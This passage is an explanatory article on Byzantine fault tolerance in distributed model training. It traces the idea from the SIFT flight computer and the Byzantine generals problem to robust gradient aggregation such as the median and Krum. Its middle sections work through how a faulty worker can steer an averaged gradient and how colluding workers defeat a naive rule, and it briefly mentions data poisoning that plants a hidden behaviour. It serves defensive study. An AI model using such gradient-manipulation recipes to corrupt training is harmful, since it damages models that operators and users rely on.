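# The worst-case Byzantine adversary in distributed learning, and why protection against it covers weaker malfunctions

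## How do many machines train one model, and what can go wrong with one of them?

Distributed learning means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. It is used when the model or the data is too big for one machine, or when the data belong to many people or organisations who will not hand them over. Each machine works on its own share, and its results go into a common model. Training Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, took 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in that period, about once every three hours.

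A faulty machine may stop working or, worse, keep running and send wrong results into the shared model. The Byzantine fault model makes the most pessimistic assumption about such a machine, that it can send anything, as if a well-informed enemy controlled it. Leslie Lamport and colleagues introduced the idea in a 1982 paper, and machine-learning researchers now apply it even to machines that nobody suspects of malice.

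### One training round

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters. A cost function measures how wrong the model's answers are on some data. The gradient of that cost is a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, which direction of change increases the cost and how fast. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this thousands of times or more.

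The standard arrangement has one server, which holds the parameters, and n workers, which compute gradients. A round goes as follows, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, an early paper on the subject:

1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker draws a sample from its own share of the data and computes the gradient on that sample.
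3. Each worker sends its gradient back.
4. The server combines the n gradients into one, subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters, and starts the next round.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ), where xₜ is the parameters in round t, γ is the step size, and g₁ to gₙ are the workers' gradients. F is the aggregation rule, the formula the server uses to combine the gradients into one. F is usually the plain average.

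Each worker computes on only a sample of the data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. Averaging the gradients of independent workers partly cancels this noise, and the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of workers, n. The average from a hundred workers is about ten times as precise as one worker's estimate.

Real systems differ from this picture in ways that matter little here, because the result is still a sum with one term per worker. Inside a data centre there is often no separate server, and the machines add up the gradients among themselves in an operation called all-reduce. A single worker may also be many machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a design in which each worker consists of thousands of GPUs.

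Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, as does most work on the subject. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis drop that assumption in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) and run several copies of the server.

### Seven workers, one of them faulty

For example, seven workers might train a model with a single parameter, currently 5.00, using a step size of 0.1. Six of them send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The result of the round then depends on what the seventh sends.

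| The seventh worker sends | Average of the seven | Parameter after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, an honest value | 1.00 | 4.90 |
| nothing, which the server counts as 0 | 0.86 | 4.91 |
| −1.0, the right size with the wrong sign | 0.71 | 4.93 |
| −100 | −13.43 | 6.34 |
| 10,000,000 | about 1.43 million | about −143,000 |

A missing reply or a flipped sign slows training a little. The first case counts the missing reply as zero, as Blanchard and colleagues do; a server that divided by the six replies it received would get exactly 1.0. Wild values do more harm: if the faulty machine sends −100, the parameter moves in the wrong direction, more than thirteen times as far as an honest round would have moved it in the right one.

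Adding honest workers does not fix this. With 700 workers, the faulty one has only a seven-hundredth of the weight in the average, but a number a hundred times larger does the same harm. Reweighting does not help either, because Blanchard and colleagues proved that under any fixed set of non-zero weights, one faulty worker can make the result any number. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that messages of moderate size, which are hard to detect, can also cause a significant loss, even when only a few machines send them.

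The usual remedy is to replace the average with another rule and leave the rest of the round unchanged. One such rule is the median, the middle of the seven numbers when sorted, which is 1.0 in every row of the table. A robust aggregation rule is one whose output stays near the honest workers' average, whatever a limited number of other workers send. As formulated in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026), the error of such a rule should be on the order of the fraction of bad workers.

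### How a worker goes wrong

The flipped sign is the only clue in the table to why the seventh worker sent what it did. There are many possible reasons, most of them mundane.

- It crashes. The machine stops and sends nothing more, and if the others have to wait for it, everything stops. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs.
- It answers late, or it sends a stale gradient, one computed from parameters that the server has since replaced. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to a figure in *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators.
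- It gets the arithmetic wrong. A defective chip returns a wrong number, sometimes without raising any error, which engineers call silent data corruption.
- Its software has a bug. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, detected 14 bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, that spoil the result without a crash or an error message. In one example the training curve took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to drift 3% from the correct one.
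- Its data are bad. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, mention low-resolution cameras, labels that a user entered by accident, and preparation code that inverts the pixels of every image. The worker does everything right, on the wrong input.
- Somebody attacks through it. An intruder has taken over the machine, or its owner joined in order to spoil the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Avent and colleagues' example of the latter is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and otherwise works normally.

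Some of these are much easier to notice than others. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. More than a third were errors from CUDA, the software layer that runs programs on the GPU, and these generally come with a message that helps locate them. Loss values of "not a number", a common sign of corrupted arithmetic, made up 0.3%.

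So most failures are easy to notice, and they slow training without corrupting the model. The aggregation rule matters for the rest, where a machine keeps running and sending numbers in the right format. Wan and colleagues warn that in these cases one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update that every worker receives, and that summing the gradients hides which machine sent the corrupted one.

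### Fault models, and the meaning of n and f

Proving that a training method survives faults requires a fault model, which specifies what a faulty component may do and how many components may be faulty. In a fault model for crashes, for example, up to two of the seven workers may stop, but every message that arrives is correct. In one for data poisoning, up to two workers may train on data that somebody has tampered with, but they otherwise follow the procedure.

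An honest worker follows the training procedure correctly on its own data. Honest workers may still disagree, because their data differ. A Byzantine worker's messages may be anything at all. It may crash, lag, miscalculate, run buggy code, train on bad data, attack, or fail in a way nobody has thought of. In the definition used in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), Byzantine workers can also collude and see everything that passes between the honest workers and the server. The term describes the behavior the model permits and does not imply that any actual machine is malicious.

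The total number of workers is n, and f is the largest number of misbehaving workers that the method is built to tolerate. The designer fixes f in advance. Boudou and colleagues note that the actual number of misbehaving workers may be lower, but their analysis assumes that it is f. The server has no list of the misbehaving workers.

They also require f to be less than half of n. If three of six workers send 1.0 and the other three send −1.0, and up to three may be faulty, the messages give no basis for trusting one group over the other. With seven workers, f can be at most 3, and some methods require a smaller f.

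Researchers who adopt the Byzantine model mostly justify it by pointing to malfunctions rather than attackers. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels, and say they use the model because the resulting behaviour is unpredictable. El Mhamdi and colleagues classify bugs, hardware defects, lost messages, hacked machines and maliciously labelled data all as Byzantine. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) opens with nearly the same list.

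### One owner or many

The faults to expect depend largely on who owns the machines. In a data centre, one operator buys the hardware, installs the software, can move data between workers and can replace any machine that looks suspect, so an attacker would first have to break in. Salpekar and colleagues sorted 678 interruptions of training on about 32,000 GPUs by cause. Faults in the GPUs' main memory were the most common, at 22.9%, while software bugs accounted for 7.1%, and numerical errors together with silent data corruption for 5.5%. The categories don't include attacks, though seven interruptions have no known cause.

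In federated learning, phones or institutions such as hospitals keep their data and send only updates to a central server. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to fail or drop out, for reasons as simple as a low battery or a lost connection. The server never sees the raw data, so a fault such as inverted pixels can go unnoticed, though an engineer in a data centre would spot it by looking at a few images. The operator also cannot vouch for the devices, and any of them may belong to someone who wants the training to fail.

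Models can also be trained over the open internet. Avraham and colleagues trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them consumer GPUs, and logged 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters using participants who had not been approved beforehand, and paid them for their contributions. A paid participant may copy someone else's update to collect the reward, even if their machine works and they have no wish to sabotage the training.

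Lidin and colleagues' system therefore tests some of the updates on small batches of data to see whether they reduce the error. It also rescales updates by their median size so that no single update can dominate. Among the seven workers, this would shrink −100 to about −1 and leave the average near 0.7, which at least points in the right direction.

Even when the machines belong to strangers, most faults are probably ordinary malfunctions. Avent and colleagues judge non-malicious failures to be generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. Blanchard and colleagues define an adversary with full knowledge of the system, but they name stalled processes and biased data samples as the likely causes of faults in practice. Protection against such an adversary can also reduce accuracy. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured a loss of around 5% for their own system, which guards against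 bad servers as well as bad workers. Why, then, design for the worst-case adversary if most faulty workers are only malfunctioning?

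## Where did the Byzantine fault model come from?

The engineers who first designed for the worst case wanted to build a computer that could fly an airliner, and they too were worried about malfunctions rather than attackers.

### A computer the airplane cannot fly without

In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer for the safety-critical functions of an airplane, according to *Software implemented fault tolerance*, SRI's short history of the project. Saving fuel was a large part of the motive. Leslie Lamport, who joined SRI during the project, explains in a 2026 developing.dev interview, *Turing Award Winner On Thinking Clearly, Paxos vs Raft, Working with Dijkstra*, that smaller control surfaces save fuel but make an airplane unstable. A pilot cannot make all the corrections needed to keep such an airplane in the air, but a computer can.

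On earlier airliners the crew could take over if a computer failed, but on the new airplanes the safety of the flight would depend on the computer. According to a University of Pisa (2017) study of the project, the target was therefore a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour during a ten-hour flight. In *SIFT*, Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) estimated that a single processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times too often. They also pointed out that nobody can confirm such a low failure rate by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so they set out to prove mathematically that the system would achieve it.

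SIFT ("software implemented fault tolerance") was a computer that ran each important task on several ordinary processors. Any processor that needed the result fetched all the copies and took the majority value, typically two out of three. Earlier research had assumed simple faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Wensley and colleagues thought this assumption no longer fitted newer chips, which could fail in complicated and subtle ways, so their design distinguished only between failed and working units and assumed nothing about how a unit fails.

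### A clock that shows two different times

Voting works only if the processors are at the same step of the program, and SIFT could tolerate a difference of about 50 microseconds between their clocks. Over a ten-hour flight the clocks would drift further apart than that, so the processors had to reset them periodically. The traditional method needs three clocks, and each processor sets its own to the median of the three. If one clock is faulty, the median is still at or between the times on the two good clocks, which is acceptable.

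This reasoning assumes that both good processors read the same time from the faulty clock. *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (Lamport and Melliar-Smith, 1985) gives an example where they read different times.

| | Its own clock | The other good clock | The faulty clock, as this processor reads it | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | 1:00 | 2:00 | 0:00 | 1:00 |
| Processor 2 | 2:00 | 1:00 | 3:00 | 2:00 |

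Each good processor sees that its own clock shows the middle reading and doesn't adjust it, so the two good clocks keep drifting apart until the system fails. An ordinary defect can cause this. Wensley and colleagues explain that if a clock sends a badly degraded pulse, two slightly different detectors may register it at different moments.

The engineers did not claim that such a fault was likely. They argued that they could not let the system fail under any condition whose probability they were unable to estimate, however implausible it looked. The method had to survive the worst thing a failed clock could do, "even though that behavior may seem unrealistically malicious", and they would exclude only behavior they could prove to be improbable enough. They began with the worst-case assumption because they needed a guarantee and had no complete list of what broken hardware does.

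Lamport had made the same assumption around 1975, before joining SRI, because he did not know what else to assume about a failed process. In the developing.dev interview, he also describes attempts at SRI to make do with three processors. A method would seem to work because the failures that could defeat it looked impossible in practice, until somebody found a plausible sequence of failures that defeated it.

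### Four processors for one fault

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport admit that the SIFT project had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough for synchronizing clocks, reading sensors and agreeing on the results of diagnostic tests. The attempts to make it work ended with a proof that they could not succeed.

They consider n processors, of which at most m are faulty; their m corresponds to f in distributed learning. Each processor holds a private value, such as the time on its clock. The processors exchange messages, and each working processor then writes down a list with one value for every processor. The lists must meet two conditions:

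1. All working processors have exactly the same list.
2. The entry for each working processor is the value it really holds.

The list entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as every working processor has the same one. Pease and colleagues named this property interactive consistency. Once it holds, the working processors can all take the median or all take the average of their lists and get the same answer.

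*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* proved that n processors, m of them faulty, can reach agreement if n is at least 3m + 1 and cannot otherwise. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four processors, and tolerating two takes seven. In a later note on the paper, Lamport writes that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault. He credits Shostak with the four-processor method and the impossibility result, Pease with the method for any number of faults, and the SIFT group with formulating the problem before he arrived. A Boeing engineer came across the work in 1986, and Lamport recalls in the interview that his reaction was "we need four".

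### Albanian generals, then Byzantine ones

Lamport thought the problem deserved more attention than a technical paper would bring it. He had noticed that a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, about philosophers who share forks at a dinner table, was more famous than its importance warranted. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Leslie Lamport* (2016), he attributes the puzzle's fame to its cute story and says he wanted a catchy story for his own problem.

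Lamport took the idea of generals from an existing puzzle in which two generals must coordinate through messengers who may never arrive. He wanted a nationality that would offend no reader, and because Albania was almost completely closed to the outside world, he first titled the paper "The Albanian Generals Problem". Jack Goldberg, a colleague at SRI, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine. He recounts this in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), and says that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem its new name.

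In the story, several divisions of the Byzantine army have camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some may be traitors who want to prevent agreement. If every general sends an opinion to all the others and everyone follows the majority, a traitor can still split the loyal generals by sending "attack" to some and "retreat" to others.

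Lamport and colleagues therefore concentrate on how one general's message reaches the rest. A commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sends.

The generals can solve the original problem by running this procedure once with each general as commander. In a computer, the commander is a unit, such as a sensor, that supplies a value, the lieutenants are the processors that use the value, and the loyal generals are the parts that work.

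### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Suppose there is a commander, two lieutenants and at most one traitor. The messages are "oral", meaning the sender fully controls their contents, so a traitorous lieutenant can misreport the commander's order. The proof compares three situations.

| The traitor | What Lieutenant 1 receives | What Lieutenant 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" from the commander; "he told me to retreat" from Lieutenant 2 | (traitor) |
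| The commander | "Attack" from the commander; "he told me to retreat" from Lieutenant 2 | "Retreat" from the commander; "he told me to attack" from Lieutenant 1 |
| Lieutenant 1 | (traitor) | "Retreat" from the commander; "he told me to attack" from Lieutenant 1 |

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered an attack, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages and cannot tell the two cases apart, so he must attack in this case too.

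The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2. If Lieutenant 1 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders a retreat, Lieutenant 2 must retreat. Lieutenant 2 receives the same messages when the commander is the traitor, and so retreats then too. But in that case both lieutenants are loyal, and Lieutenant 1 attacks while Lieutenant 2 retreats, which violates IC1.

More messages would not help the lieutenants. Pease and colleagues proved that three processors, one of them faulty, cannot guarantee agreement even with unlimited rounds of messages, because the faulty one can keep its messages consistent with both explanations.

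Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and refer them to the rigorous 1980 version. *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1993) supports this warning. It reports an error in a later algorithm of this type, even though the algorithm's inventors had published a proof that it was correct.

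### From three generals to 3m + 1

The proof reduces larger groups to the case of three. Suppose a method let six generals cope with two traitors. The proof calls these six the Albanian generals, keeping the old name. Three Byzantine generals could then act out the six Albanians among themselves. The Byzantine commander would play the Albanian commander and one lieutenant, and each Byzantine lieutenant would play two Albanian lieutenants.

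If one of the three Byzantines is a traitor, at most two of the six Albanians are traitors, which the supposed method can handle. All the Albanian lieutenants simulated by loyal Byzantines would then obey the same order, and the loyal Byzantines could follow it. Three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so no method can exist for six generals with two traitors. The same argument rules out any method for m traitors among 3m or fewer generals.

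Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, which is all that clocks need, is as hard as exact agreement. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could ensure that loyal lieutenants settle on times within ten minutes of each other and of a loyal commander's time. The commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other and copy that decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants would always make the same decision, since their times differ by at most ten minutes. The generals would then have reached exact agreement, which is impossible for three generals with one traitor.

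### How four generals manage it

The problem is solvable with a fourth general. Lamport and colleagues call their method OM(1), for oral messages and one traitor. They assume that messages between generals arrive unaltered, and that the receiver knows who sent each message and can tell when one is missing.

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. A lieutenant who receives nothing takes the order to be "retreat".
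2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three values, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and obeys the majority.

Suppose first that Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2, and something arbitrary from Lieutenant 3, so the majority is "attack" whatever the traitor sends. The same is true for Lieutenant 2, even if the traitor sends him a different message. Both loyal lieutenants therefore attack, as IC1 and IC2 require.

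Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. The lieutenants are all loyal and pass on what they received, so each has two votes for attack and one for retreat, and all three attack. If the commander instead sends one "attack", one "retreat" and nothing to the third lieutenant, the missing order counts as "retreat", so all three retreat by two votes to one. The commander can choose which action the lieutenants take but cannot make them act differently from one another. IC2 requires nothing when the commander is disloyal.

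With more traitors, the generals repeat the relaying. Each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller version of the same procedure, so m traitors require m + 1 rounds of messages. The number of messages in the last round alone grows from 6 for four generals and one traitor to 120 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors. The generals can combine some messages, but Lamport and colleagues expected that they would still need many.

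### What signatures change

The impossibility proof relies on a lieutenant's ability to misreport an order, which signatures take away. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature.

With signed orders, three generals are enough to handle one traitor. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he cannot forge the loyal commander's signature on a "retreat" order, so Lieutenant 1 has only the genuine order to attack. If the commander is the traitor and signs both an "attack" and a "retreat" order, the lieutenants show each other what they received, see that he signed both, and know he is the traitor. They then both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "retreat if the orders conflict", so they do the same thing.

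With signed messages, the loyal generals can agree on what a commander ordered no matter how many traitors there are, but the order may still be a bad one. If three of five processors are faulty, the other two can agree on what everyone sent and still be outvoted. A system that takes majority votes therefore needs at least 2m + 1 processors to tolerate m faulty ones, which is the number Lamport gives in his note on the 1980 paper.

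Distributed learning usually gets much the same benefit without signatures, because one trusted server receives all the gradients. A Byzantine worker therefore cannot send different values to different receivers, and f only has to stay below n/2 rather than n/3. If the server is replicated, a worker can again send each copy a different gradient.

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the assumption about faulty components more than the original problem of reaching agreement. SIFT's processors had to agree on a value, even a meaningless one from a broken sensor, and Lamport and colleagues suggest installing several sensors to deal with bad readings. A single training server doesn't need to reach agreement, but it has to get a good gradient out of a set that contains bad ones.

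### Traitors as broken machines

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982) begins with malfunctioning components that give conflicting information to different parts of a computer system. Its practical examples are faulty circuits, clocks and radar sites. A worn input unit can put a borderline voltage on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. So connecting all the processors to the same wire does not guarantee that they get the same value.

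Lamport and colleagues distinguish broken machines from hostile ones only where they explain how to make signatures. Simple arithmetic is enough to protect signatures against "random malfunction". Each processor has a secret odd number K, and signs a message M by multiplying it by K and keeping the remainder after division by P, a fixed power of two. With P = 16 and K = 3, the signature of the message 5 is 15. To check it, another processor multiplies the signature by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 3, since 15 × 11 = 165 leaves a remainder of 5. If a fault changes the message to 6 but not the signature, the check fails. With P = 2³², a random signature has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing.

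This scheme would not stop an intelligent opponent, who could easily work out 3 from 11 and sign anything. Lamport and colleagues say that signing becomes a cryptography problem when a "malicious intelligence", such as a person trying to disrupt the system, controls the processor.

Lamport has complained that most people missed this distinction. In his note on the 1980 paper, he writes that its digital signatures were a metaphor, because they had to be secure only against random failure. Engineers took the term literally, ruled signatures out because real cryptography was expensive, and built systems with 3m + 1 processors where 2m + 1 would have been enough. The extra processors protected against an intelligent adversary, although the engineers expected only malfunctions.

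*The Implementation of Reliable Distributed Multiprocess Systems* (Lamport, 1978) distinguished a component that "fails", meaning that it stops completely, from one that "malfunctions", meaning that it continues but does something incorrectly. Lamport later wrote that the paper considered actual malicious behavior, rather than using malice only as a metaphor for unpredictable failure. So real enemies were part of the early theory, although the aircraft project that produced the Byzantine generals problem was concerned with hardware.

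### The price of assuming nothing

Lamport and colleagues end the 1982 paper by warning that tolerating arbitrary malfunctions takes extra processors, extra rounds and many messages. They thought that any solution would inherently need substantial resources, and that the only way to reduce this need was to assume something about how components fail. For example, designers often assume that a computer may stop responding but will never respond incorrectly. Lamport and colleagues considered such assumptions unacceptable where a system needs extremely high reliability.

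That condition clearly holds for a computer that keeps an airplane in the air. It is less clear that it holds for training a model, where a failure wastes time and money but the operator can often try again. Lamport himself later designed Paxos, a widely used algorithm for keeping several computers in agreement, for computers that fail by stopping, because industry was by then mainly interested in that kind of failure.

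## What may the adversary know and do, and why is that the worst case?

Machine-learning researchers applied the Byzantine fault model to gradient descent in 2017, 35 years after Lamport and colleagues named it. *Distributed Robust Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2014) had already studied a similar problem. Several machines each fit a model to part of the data, some of them may return arbitrary results, and one machine merges the fitted models once, at the end. The paper measures a merging method by its breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted inputs that can make the output arbitrarily bad. The breakdown point is zero for an average and one half for a median.

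Feng and colleagues also asked where bad data would do the most harm. Suppose each of ten machines runs a method that tolerates up to 20% bad data. If all the bad data are on one machine, 2% of the whole data set is enough to ruin that machine's result, and with it the average of the ten. If the results are instead merged with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, at least 10% of the whole data set must be bad to ruin the merged result.

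Gradient descent gives an adversary more opportunities, because the server merges messages thousands of times and the adversary can respond to each new set of parameters. Blanchard and colleagues took up this case in March 2017, and the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and attackers among the causes of failure. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) begins with attackers and has in view federated learning on phones, which outsiders can easily reprogram and control.

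### The adversary moves last

In each training round, the adversary acts after the honest workers compute their gradients and before the server combines the messages. It can therefore use everything it is allowed to know to choose a message for each worker it controls.

In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the Byzantine workers know F and every gradient that the honest workers propose. Chen and colleagues also let them know all the data on all the machines, the programs that the workers and the server run, and the outcomes of the server's random choices. Blanchard and colleagues didn't need to include random choices, because their F involves none.

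*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) formally defines what the adversary may know. A Byzantine worker's message in round k may depend on what every worker sent in rounds 1 to k, but not on later rounds, when the honest workers will draw fresh random samples. Chen and colleagues' adversary can know more about later rounds because their honest workers use all their data in every round, so the gradients can be computed in advance from the data and the parameters.

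Each Byzantine worker may send any list of numbers of the right length, or nothing. The f Byzantine workers may coordinate and change their messages from round to round. In Chen and colleagues' version, the set of Byzantine workers may also change between rounds. Sending nothing gains the adversary little, because the server replaces a missing message with zeros or some other value.

The model does not need to specify what the adversary wants. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions for any f vectors in any f of the n positions, even if those vectors depend on the honest ones:

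- **Direction:** ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, where g is the true gradient, E[F] is the rule's average output and α is a fixed angle below 90 degrees. On average, the output has to point roughly the same way as the true gradient.
- **Size:** the typical size of the output, measured by its moments up to the fourth, stays within limits set by the honest gradients.

The word "any" makes this the worst case. The first condition also excludes a trivial kind of robustness that Yin and colleagues point out. If the server ignored its workers and always output zero, no Byzantine worker could affect it, but it would learn nothing.

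### Steering an average

An adversary with these powers has complete control of a plain average. If the other n − 1 messages add up to S and the adversary wants the average to be u, its worker sends

v = n·u − S,

because (S + v)/n is then exactly u. Suppose six honest workers send gradients that sum to 6.0 and the adversary wants an average of −1. The seventh worker sends 7 × (−1) − 6.0 = −13. With a step size of 0.1, a parameter that stands at 5.00 moves to 5.10 instead of 4.90. If the adversary would rather have the parameter at 8 after this round, the average must be −30 and the message −216. With millions of parameters, the worker does the same sum for each one.

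Blanchard and colleagues' proof for weighted sums uses the same argument. If worker i has weight λᵢ and the Byzantine worker is number n, it sends the target minus the weighted sum of the other messages, all divided by λₙ. With a smaller weight, it just sends a larger message. If the server gives the seventh worker a weight of 0.01 and the other six 0.165 each, forcing −1 takes a message of −199. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which worker is Byzantine.

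*Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) notes that this attack is simple but not optimal, because the message must be large when there are many workers, and the server is likely to notice it. With 1,000 workers whose honest gradients are all 1, the message would have to be −1,999.

Knowing the honest gradients lets the adversary control the average precisely, but the freedom to send any number is enough for unlimited damage. To choose exactly −13, the adversary must know that the honest gradients sum to 6.0. A worker that sees only its own data can guess. If its gradient is 1.1, it might assume that the other six are similar and send −7 − 6.6 = −13.6, which gives an average of −1.09. A worker that knows nothing can still send −100 or −10 million.

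When the server uses a rule that resists extreme values, coordination among the Byzantine workers can matter more than how extreme their values are. Suppose the server takes the median of seven messages, and four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. If all three Byzantine workers send −10 million, the median is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if they had all sent 0.7, so sending more extreme values doesn't help them. Coordination does help them, because if one of the three sent +10 million by mistake, the median would be 0.9.

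### Two workers that help each other

Collusion can defeat a rule that looks safe. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One Byzantine worker cannot fool this rule with an extreme value, because that value is far from everything else, but two workers can fool it by colluding.

Suppose the server picks the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, which is always the message closest to the average. Five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the adversary wants the server to pick −1. One Byzantine worker sends −1, and the other sends −11 to pull the average of all seven messages down to −1. The server then picks −1. The adversary needs to know the rule, but only roughly what the honest workers are sending, since the server would still pick −1 if the average landed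 anywhere between −6 and −0.1.

The remedy, Krum, scores each message only by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With seven workers and f = 2, the message −1 now scores 10.85, because its three nearest neighbours are all honest and far away, while 1.0 scores 0.06. The message −11 no longer has any influence. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n and honest gradients that are not too noisy compared with the size of the true gradient.

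### Why more power never does less harm

The claim that this adversary is the worst case rests on a short argument. A strategy is any procedure that turns what the adversary sees into messages for its workers to send. The argument keeps fixed the aggregation rule, the honest workers, f, and some measure of harm, such as the distance between the output and the honest average.

Now compare two adversaries. The first sees only its own workers' data, and the second sees everything. Whatever recipe the first one follows, the second can follow too, by ignoring the extra information. In the example above, it could send −13.6 as if it did not know the honest sum. The same holds for actions. An adversary that can send any number can also restrict itself to flipping signs. So the stronger adversary's set of strategies contains the weaker one's, and the maximum over a larger set is at least as large:

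if A ⊆ B, then max harm over A ≤ max harm over B.

The Byzantine adversary of Chen and colleagues is at the top of this ordering because it knows everything that could affect the round and its workers can send anything.

The argument compares only the best attack available to each adversary. A Byzantine worker that happens to send 1.0 does no harm. Extra power also doesn't always let an adversary do more damage. When one of the seven workers in the original example is faulty and the server takes the median, the result is 1.0 whatever that worker sends, so the strongest and weakest adversaries do equally little damage. The maximum is taken over every conceivable attack, including some that no computer could carry out in a reasonable time, so the guarantee may be stronger than needed against practical attackers.

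### What the adversary cannot do

The adversary has complete control over its own f workers only. It cannot pose as an honest worker or change an honest worker's messages. It cannot delay those messages either, since the rounds are synchronous and the server treats silence as a fault. In Chen and colleagues' basic model it cannot alter the data stored on the machines, although they show that their method still works if the adversary corrupts the data on at most f machines. It also cannot tamper with the server. If it could, it would write the parameters directly, whatever the aggregation rule.

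Other researchers assume different limits on the adversary. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate their design with seven workers, three of them Byzantine, and four servers, one of them Byzantine. *Giskard* (2026) uses cryptography to keep participants' updates private in decentralized learning, so it assumes that the adversary has too little computing power to break the encryption. It also assumes that the adversary chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts.

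| | What the Byzantine workers know, or cannot do | Most Byzantine workers among seven |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues (Krum) | know the rule and all honest gradients | 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | also know all data, all programs and the server's random bits | 3 |
| Alistarh and colleagues | know all messages up to the current round | 3 |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | know the training data and overhear honest gradients | 3 |
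| *Giskard* | cannot break encryption or switch victims | 1 |

All these papers call their adversary Byzantine, so the word alone does not tell a reader what a guarantee covers.

Without further assumptions, no method can tolerate more than three Byzantine workers out of seven, because when two equal halves of the workers disagree, the server has no basis for trusting either. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) includes a formal proof of this limit.

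Below that limit, the designer still has to choose f, usually with little evidence. Yang and colleagues describe it as a crude upper bound on the real number of Byzantine machines. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from past failures, which is reasonable for hardware but less so for attackers, who may not have attacked before. If an operator sets f = 1 and two workers are Byzantine, the proof no longer applies.

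### Assumptions that are likely to be true

Designers have two reasons to assume this adversary even though most faults are ordinary. First, like SIFT's engineers, they do not have to predict how machines will break. Second, the protection does not depend on keeping the method secret. An attacker who reads the server's source code gains no advantage that the proof does not already cover.

David Powell, a French specialist in fault tolerance, gave the first reason a more exact form in 1992. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, a set of lecture slides, defines the coverage of an assumption as the probability that it holds in the real system. The probability that the system works is then

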